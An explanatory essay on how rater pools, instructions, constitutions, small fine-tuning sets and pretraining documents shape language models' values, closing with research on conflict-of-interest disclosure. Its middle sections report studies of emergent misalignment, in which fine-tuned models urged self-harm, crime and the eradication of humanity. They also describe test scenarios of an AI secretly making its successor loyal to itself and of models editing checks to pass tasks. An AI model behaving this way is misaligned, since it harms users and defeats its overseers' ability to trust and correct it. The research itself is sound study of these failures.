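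Training on everyone's ratings cut toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the gap between the model trained on women's ratings and the one trained on men's. That gap may be small partly because people within each group disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity was only 0.38 within each group, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers' way of handling disagreement made a bigger difference than the raters' gender.

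| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 |
| The average for each answer | −22.9 |
| The majority's rating | −15.8 |
| The first rater's rating | −14.6 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −3.9 |

Using the majority's rating improved the model by 8.4 points less than keeping every rating did. Having less data could explain some of this gap, since a majority vote turns about three ratings into one, but averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, while the average rounds to 2, so one person's strong objection still has some effect. Accepting only unanimous ratings would have discarded about 85% of the answers.

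In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether raters who resemble the public produce a model closer to what the public says it wants. They trained one copy of a Llama model on comparisons from all 1,394 PRISM raters with usable data, and another on comparisons from a panel of 145, drawn by lottery to match the US population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education.

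The researchers compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 generated 3,000 questions from the principles and judged the answers. It chose the panel's model over the full pool's model 61.8% of the time.

That result is weaker support for representative recruitment than it looks, because only 56 of the 145 panel members were from PRISM's US sample. Another copy of the model, trained on a group of 230 PRISM raters selected to represent the United States, lost to the panel's model 57.6% of the time. It seems unlikely that a mostly foreign panel captured Americans' wishes better than Americans did.

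Another version of the experiment also casts doubt on representativeness as the explanation for the panel's success. It used every rater but weighted each by her chance of being drawn for the panel. Sana and colleagues prove that these weights give the same training objective as the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. If the explanation were right, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel's model. It beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Even that small gain may have another cause, because the weighting also stopped people who made many comparisons from counting for more.

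The panel's larger gain may be due to the particular 145 people drawn. It may also be due to repetition, since training went through their comparisons about 20 times and the full pool's twice. Training for fewer steps did not change the ranking, but drawing several panels would be a better check.

Age may divide people more than the characteristics that Ali and colleagues tested, but neither experiment compared models trained on younger and older raters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations between 28 models and 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, and found that age was the main source of disagreement about which models were best. All three work for Prolific, which benefits if developers think they need a more varied pool of raters.

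### What xAI told its tutors

A developer can also keep the same raters and change their instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes a test for models that judge answers about images. The researchers revised the raters' instructions after several trial runs, and the share of cases in which all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. This shows that instructions can change the ratings, but the researchers did not train models on the two sets of ratings to see how much the resulting models would differ.

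xAI used instructions to try to change its chatbot's treatment of politics. In February 2025 Business Insider described internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a document that told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its ten principles included being unbiased, not moralising and not following popular narratives uncritically. Unless a user raised them, Grok was to avoid topics such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, as well as activism on politics and climate.

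xAI taught these principles through marked examples in the document. In one, Grok said that it is possible to be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI marked this as a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". It also rejected an answer about the US border for leaving out the government's critics. But it praised an answer that criticised the "one-drop rule" for perpetuating discrimination. This historical American rule counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black.

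Four xAI workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One of them said the process seemed designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. If so, xAI was changing both its raters and their instructions. Another worker, who had done similar work elsewhere, called it "very normal work".

xAI's tutors, like InstructGPT's contractors, were there to apply the developer's views. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, said that xAI seemed to be the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance. He also said that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on polarising issues, which makes the comparison hard to check.

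### Grok's answers in July 2025

The New York Times asked Grok questions from an ideology survey and tracked its answers over time. By 11 July 2025, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about the government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

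Many of the examples in the tutors' document concerned race and gender. If the tutors' work had driven the change, the model would most likely have moved clearly to the right on discrimination.

It is also unclear whether the tutors caused Grok's moves to the right, because xAI was making other changes. It released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. It was also editing Grok's standing instructions, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Changes to this text take effect immediately and require no work from raters. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then removed it within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

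### Clinicians and ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, talk about harming themselves, or rely on the chatbot emotionally. It has published figures for the change. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's answers and advised on what a good answer should do, so they influenced the instructions as well as the ratings.

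OpenAI estimated that answers that fell short of its standards were 65% to 80% less common after the update. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI produced the first estimate itself. The second came from clinicians in its own network, which had also helped define what counted as a good answer. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists differ about some of these conversations. The comparison with GPT-4o also reflects everything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

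The improvement may well be real, and a psychiatrist is better able than most raters to notice that an answer encourages a delusion. OpenAI could measure the clinicians' contribution by training the same model with and without their material and asking independent clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

### What the model had already learned

The same raters following the same instructions can produce different reward models. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. When scoring one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, reward models built on Google's Gemma tend to give high scores to "Love", while those built on Meta's Llama tend to give them to "Freedom". More generally, the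 Gemma versions give higher scores to words about relationships, and the Llama versions to words about individual achievement.

The researchers trained reward models from both base models on the same preference comparisons. The gap between them narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference, which is more than 8,000 hours of work at five minutes each. Even after that many comparisons, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others.

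One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and the models trained in this experiment were small. However, Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between much larger Llama and Gemma models, which suggests that it isn't limited to small models.

Demonstrations can change a model's values much faster than preference comparisons do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to write 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They asked models these questions at many points during training and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

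Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real conversations with GPT-3.5 raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The model reached that level in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on another set of demonstrations, Alpaca, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

Later training on a popular set of preference comparisons usually had less effect, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values. If both answers support immigration, a rater who opposes it can only pick the clearer or shorter one. When the researchers created pairs that differed clearly in their values, preference training did change the values the model expressed. A developer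 that recruits more varied raters may therefore also need to show them more varied answers.

For one test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 11 training sets from 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The share of Democratic answers rose in steps from 0% to 100% across the sets. The researchers used each party's majority answer rather than hired raters' judgments, so the data leaves out disagreement within each party.

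On questions covered in training, the resulting models favoured the majority's answers more heavily than the training data did. If Democrats supplied 70% of the answers, for example, the model would typically agree with them more than 70% of the time. This exaggeration was much smaller when models reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, the models also moved towards the majority, but by less.

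Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the leanings they had created. A second round of demonstrations with a roughly even mix brought every model back to an even split. Preference comparisons with an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. For some models, no mix restored balance when the training sequence included reinforcement learning. Comparisons from a balanced group of raters may therefore do little to correct a political leaning that a developer discovers late.

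### A constitution in place of raters

Some developers replace many of their raters' judgments with a written constitution. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, then learns to imitate the rewritten versions. A model also compares pairs of answers using such principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model. Anthropic first used this method to make answers less harmful, while people continued to judge how helpful they were.

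A constitution gives the few people who write and review it, and any outside advisers they choose to listen to, much more influence than a single rater has. Replacing one rater among 1,000 hardly changes the reward, but adding a clause changes the rule for every comparison the clause covers. A clause about respecting family duties could make the chatbot advise a woman to stay with her sick father, regardless of what most graduates or carers would prefer.

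Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. But the same is true of raters who all follow one company's instructions. Anyone can read and criticise a published constitution, whereas the public learned about xAI's instructions because journalists obtained them.

Many people can also contribute to a constitution. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes to produce the principles that Sana and colleagues used in their test. Someone still had to reduce those statements to 75 clauses and decide how to word them.

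Human contributors still make important choices when a model compares the answers. They can write the first demonstrations, select the prompts and check the model's verdicts. Suppose a psychiatrist reviews 200 verdicts on conversations with suicidal users and finds that the judging model rewards answers that list a helpline and then end the conversation. If she persuades the developer to reword the clause behind those verdicts, she will affect far more conversations than she would by rating 200 answers herself.

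A model that applies a constitution also has biases of its own, and telling it whose views to represent may not correct them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes tests in which language models were told to rate texts from the perspective of a particular group, such as Black women. The instruction raised or lowered all of a model's ratings, but the direction was not reliably related to the group's views. Raising the ratings helped when they had started too low, as they had for politeness. For offensiveness, the more a model's ratings rose, the further they usually moved from the group's own ratings.

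A judging or teaching model can also pass on its leanings when it works on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues took models with political, religious or educational leanings, had them answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same leanings. A reviewer who checked the mathematics answers against a constitution would probably have found nothing wrong.

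## How small sets of commissioned text change a model

A developer may need very few example texts to change a model's values. In 2021 two OpenAI researchers used 80 short texts by one hired writer to change how GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered questions about beauty, medicine and politics.

### Eighty answers by one writer

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. For example, they wanted it to treat beauty as subjective and not to diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad topics such as history and science and 10 on subjects the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

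The writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, so the whole set is at most about 27,000 words, much shorter than most novels. Solaiman and Dennison supplied outlines for the ten sensitive questions. They gave no outlines for the other 70, but they checked those answers and changed some to fit their positions.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on this set and tested them on 40 new questions, 34 of which resembled nothing in the training set. Three raters from the supplier Surge AI scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives the average scores for the largest model.

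| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics, such as beauty | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

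Before fine-tuning, the model answered a question about treating cancer by recommending a diet and casting doubt on oncologists. Afterwards it told the user to see a doctor, who would explain options such as surgery and chemotherapy. The fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 tests of general ability.

Good prose explains part of the improvement. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned another copy of each model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. A program that detects abusive language rated these copies' answers as less toxic than the original models' but more toxic than those of the copies trained on the 80 answers. The writer's skill also seems to have mattered. In a first attempt, one of them wrote the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote poorly and tended to give more biased answers, though they did not investigate why.

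An answer scored high in this experiment if it matched the researchers' position, whether or not that position was right. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that they wrote from an American point of view, and think the same method could teach a model nearly any position. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) therefore calls for attention to the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators in such projects. In Solaiman and Dennison's project, the engineers had the most power because they chose the positions and could overrule the writer.

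GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so it had no habits from assistant training for the 80 answers to override. A set of that size would probably change a present-day chatbot less, especially if the developer kept training it on other material.

### Bad advice that spreads beyond its subject

Solaiman and Dennison got roughly the changes they wanted. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow training set can also change a model in ways unrelated to the set's subject. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the model's answers on other subjects: it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

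Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same faulty code, but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Since the code barely changed, the model must have learned something from the context, which determines whether the assistant is helping a student who asked for faulty code or giving it to a customer without warning.

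Bad advice has the same effect in other fields. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In every field, fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly malicious, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

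Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the grader set aside absurd responses, which were more common after training on obviously wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. A bad rubric could therefore do similar harm even if nobody wrote a bad answer.

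One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training it on consistently harmful advice makes it more likely to act like a malicious character. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the models trained on bad advice reduced such answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause, partly because each group has tested its explanation on different models and data.

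### When the effect appears

Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models under the same conditions. They fine-tuned each on 13 datasets and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they measured the change as a share of the largest increase possible:

change = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

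A model that gave bad answers 10% of the time before training and 55% after it has a change of 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Comparison models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, though Qwen may have changed little because the fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of its unusual architecture. At the other extreme, Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used language models to judge the answers.

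A developer can also miss the effect by asking the wrong questions. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but the wider test showed an increase of 0.18 in discriminatory answers.

The share of bad examples also matters, though the evidence on how much is confusing. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. They warn in the abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data badly damages performance in the field but not moral conduct, yet they call both effects insignificant in the results section and dramatic in the conclusion. Their description of the graphs is more precise. In finance, health and law, moral conduct got noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and in programming it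 did not get worse at all. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and benefits when developers worry about data quality.

Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a harm detector rated worst did not change the rate significantly. The detector was more useful when half the advice was good, because it could tell good advice from bad. A reviewer who removes only the most shocking answers from a bad batch may therefore leave the most influential ones.

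The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. A dataset that is harmless for one model may therefore be risky for another.

### What this means for a technical expert

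If a mechanic whom a supplier hires to answer questions about brakes is honest and makes only occasional mistakes, his work probably won't affect the model's values. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally, rather than on deliberately wrong answers generated by a model. They found broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

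One dishonest mechanic could teach the model something dangerous about brakes, but he is unlikely to do much damage to its character. If 300 people contribute equally to a dataset and one of them makes up all his answers, only a third of 1% of the data is fake.

Instructions given to every contributor are a greater risk. Suppose a car-repair chain commissions training material from 300 mechanics and tells them all to recommend new brake discs whether or not the customer needs them. Each answer might look like ordinary sales advice, but nearly all would teach the model to cheat the person asking. None of the studies above tested sales advice, but their results give the developer a reason to check whether the model has become less honest about medicine or money as well as brakes.

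Some experts have good reasons to write harmful examples. A security specialist may write faulty code so that a model learns to recognise it. She should explain this purpose in the example, and the developer should keep the explanation when preparing the data. If someone removes the explanation to save space, the model may learn to write faulty code for users who want working code.

A developer that notices the problem can, in at least some cases, repair it with a little further training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples.

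### Adding good examples during pretraining

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, such as research papers on how a real system might deceive people and descriptions of films in which computers turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave.

Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents. One model's extra documents described AI systems that behaved badly when a lot was at stake, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well. Language models wrote all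 the extra documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The test has 4,174 questions, each offering one good and one bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action. Tice and colleagues had generated extra documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, which therefore test whether what a model learns from the documents carries over to new situations.

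The last column of the table gives the scores after all four models went through the same later training, first on about two million example conversations and then on preference comparisons.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents | Questions with matching documents, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
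| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Training on documents about good conduct cut the model's score from 45% to 9%, and the effect was just as clear on questions without matching documents. Later training narrowed the gap between this model and the ordinary one from 36 points to 22. When the prompt described each model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on these documents scored 9% and the ordinary model scored 34%.

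The starting figure of 45% is close to the 50% a model would score by choosing at random, or by always picking the first option, since Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders. The ordinary model was also the most inclined to favour options in one position. It may therefore have had little idea what an AI would do, and some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer rather than from giving up bad intentions.

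The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse is weaker. Documents about bad conduct made no difference on the questions that had no matching documents, and after later training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to train away. But when they added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted, and the models still scored about 45% after later training.

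The models were small, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per recipe. They also left out some of the later training that large developers now use, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The extra documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. In a separate experiment, the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

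One per cent comes to 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words. A person who wrote 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need about 16,000 years to produce it. Adding a tenth of that amount at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well, with a score of 15% after later training. Even that would take one writer about 1,600 years. Paid authors can't supply text on this scale, but they can influence it by choosing the situations and principles that a language model turns into thousands of documents.

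### Stories written to be training data

Several small projects are trying to improve future models by producing stories about good AI. Their supporters call the idea "hyperstition", meaning a story that helps to make itself true. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full time.

Hyperstition AI, a project led by Aaron Silverbook, has released 5,000 novels written by language models. Most retell well-known plots that are out of copyright, partly because models are bad at knowing when to end a story. *Silicon Morality Plays*, the project's first report, mentions a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and helpful AI companion. Silverbook explains in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that a $5,000 grant went towards the cost of generating the text, so the money paid for computing rather than authors.

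Tice and colleagues tested fiction of this kind, including work from Silverbook's team. One set contained about 5,200 retold stories with good AI characters, and another about 29,000 stories about an unfamiliar being with an admirable character. Both did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices, though much of the difference may be because those documents closely resembled the test. Much of the text in fiction is also about scenery, plot and other characters. *Special Persona Training*, the project's second report, describes training a model on stories about benevolent angelic beings and then telling it to imitate them. The method worked, but less well than dense, repetitive statements about how good the beings are, though that comparison is tentative.

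This makes it less likely that anyone will be paid to write a subtle novel about AI. In *Machining Friction*, the critic rhorst observes that researchers value such texts for the pattern they contain, and guesses that the texts are "mind-numbingly dull". Solaiman and Dennison's failed first attempt suggests that skilled writing may matter more in fine-tuning, where a model closely copies the style of a few answers.

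CaML and Sentient Futures offer $5,000 in prizes through *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, a project on animals and other non-human minds. They ask readers to generate essays and stories with an online tool, and want ideas from many people so that the stories will be varied. The project's guide, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, calls for AI characters that weigh competing interests and admit uncertainty.

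The case for these projects is that models will learn about AI from whatever text they are trained on, and much of that text is now about machines that betray people. Tice and colleagues got better results by adding good examples than by removing text about AI, and adding text is easier than finding and deleting every story about an AI that kills people. People who will never be hired by a developer can also contribute. A farm vet, for example, may know more than any engineer about how a considerate machine would treat cattle.

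### Who chooses the outlook

The worry is that a few funders could decide a model's values. CaML and Sentient Futures say they want training material that represents "values this community already holds". Many people would welcome an AI that takes cruelty to animals into account, but a dairy farmer might object if it treated her work as morally wrong. These funders are promoting a cause that the people who will use the models had no say in choosing, though they have no product to protect, unlike a developer that pays scholars who judge it.

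The guide also tells contributors not to mention training data, AI influence or the project in their pieces. There is an innocent reason for this: a story that keeps mentioning its purpose is a poor example of good conduct. But a human reader, or a developer that collects the piece from the web, may mistake it for one person's independent opinion.

A small prize fund is unlikely to have much influence through volume alone. If it produced 1,000 essays of 1,500 words each, that would be about 2 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added 2,500 times as much to the main stage of pretraining. The essays would have far more influence if a developer used them for fine-tuning, or had a language model write thousands of variations on each. Either way, the developer would be choosing to adopt the funder's values, and it could equally choose someone else's. A richer group, such as a meat producers' association,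 could pay for far more text than a charity can.

### Describing good conduct and showing it

A model might also learn to describe good conduct without behaving well. Tice and colleagues measured which of two written actions a model chose, and they acknowledge that their small models could not handle more realistic tests with tools and long tasks. Many of their documents explain why an AI considered a bad action and rejected it. A model could learn to produce such explanations whenever a question looks like a moral test, and still cut corners on other tasks.

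The personality tests give some reason for concern. Before further training, the model trained on documents about good conduct scored lower than the ordinary model on manipulativeness and psychopathy. Further training removed most of the differences between models, although the gap on the two-choice questions remained. The model may have learned a fairly narrow lesson about the situations the documents described.

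A better test would use a larger model that can do work on a computer. Researchers could train one copy with documents about good conduct and one without, then ask both to fix a program so that it passes a set of checks. Each copy would be able to cheat by secretly editing the checks, and nothing in the task would mention ethics or AI. If the copy trained with the documents cheated less often, the documents would have changed how it acts as well as what it says.

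## Disclosure, separation and other safeguards

A conflict of interest arises when a supplier ranks its own customers' models, or when a scholar reviews a company that pays her. The main remedies are to disclose the payment, give the two jobs to different people, choose contributors by fairer rules, and make developers publish more. Hidden test questions and voting methods that make lying pointless can restrain an individual rater, but they don't address these conflicts.

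### What a disclosure should list

Disclosure reveals interests that the person relying on a judgment can't otherwise see. A developer that trains a model on a physician's rubric needs to know if the physician owns shares in a video consultation company. A newspaper reader needs to know if someone writing about a developer has been paid by it.

"I consult for technology companies" tells the reader very little. A useful statement would cover:

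- who paid, including the developer behind any supplier
- how much, and when
- what the work was
- what instructions came with it
- whether the payer can stop or change what the contributor publishes.

Disclosing the size of a fee helps readers judge the conflict of interest, because $500 is a much smaller temptation than $50,000. Disclosing the instructions shows whether a rubric expresses its author's views or the company's. If readers know that a contract forbids an adviser to mention unpublished research, they know that her article may leave something out. Bansal and Maini's proposed financial statement would give similar information about suppliers.

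Contributors who don't know which developer they work for couldn't write such a statement unless the supplier released the name.

Some recent papers declare ties to AI companies, in varying detail. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) states that two of its authors used to work as contractors for OpenAI's health and safety initiatives, and that this work was unrelated to the paper and ended before they began the research. The disclosure doesn't include their tasks or fees, so readers can't check whether the work was unrelated.

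The declaration in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) is more specific about the task. The software company Canvas Medical paid for clinicians to write the study's rubrics. Those clinicians are co-authors, as are four of the company's employees or contractors.

Unpaid ties can matter too. *After the Award* (2026) examines programmes that give academics access to AI models, and its author declares access through one of them. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research that uses language models, requires researchers to list funding, free access, past affiliations, shares and family ties, whether or not they think these made a difference. Marks and Vollberg (2026) include a completed copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*.

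In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), a general practitioner, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and disclosed his interests unusually fully. He declares that his consultancy could sell advice on the subject and that finding that the models fail would keep his project going. He also declares that he raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing early results, and that this made failure more likely. These disclosures help readers judge the direction of any bias and how much it could affect the results.

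### When disclosure makes advice worse

Readers may not know how far to discount a conflicted opinion, and disclosing the conflict may change the opinion itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both possibilities with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Each estimator saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed how much money it held. The adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, sent the estimator a written suggestion beforehand. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high.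 Estimators in one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser earned money, and estimators in the other did not.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
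| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not fully offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

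The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16. This doesn't show that disclosure worked, because the individual guesses were further off, and those that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. Students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate by accident.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

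Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects readers to apply. If she wants them to believe a figure of 100 and expects them to subtract a fifth, she has to tell them 125. She may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

The evidence for moral licensing in general is shaky. In an earlier study, people who had written about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports no such effect in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. These attempts did not involve disclosure. Strategic exaggeration could explain the coin and house results without moral licensing.

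The main result has held up better. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one direct replication of the house-price study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no sign that advisees guessed less accurately, but they did lose money when she combined her data with the original study's.

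### The dispute over disclosure

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and estimators learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found less bias when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found less bias when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so an adviser who went outside it had plainly lied, and the estimator often found out before the next round. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely think her patients need them, and nobody shows the patients the right answer afterwards. This difference is real,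 although Cain is defending his own experiments.

For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure works best for questions whose answers a developer could have checked anyway. A paediatrician who skews a dose of fever medicine to suit a drug company risks being caught, because a reviewer can check the dose. But the reviewer cannot look up how much weight a rubric on assisted dying should give to a patient's independence.

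Warnings may also fail to change what people believe. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some learned that the source of the suggestion wanted to push their answer up or down, but these warnings had no significant effect, and answers still followed the suggestions.

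Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* found that a disclosed conflict lowers readers' trust in an economics paper by 30% on average. But *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people may trust an adviser less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would frustrate an interest she has just revealed. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases when people can decline quietly. Rejecting advice may therefore be harder for an engineer who meets the adviser every week to discuss her rubric than for someone reading her views in a newspaper.

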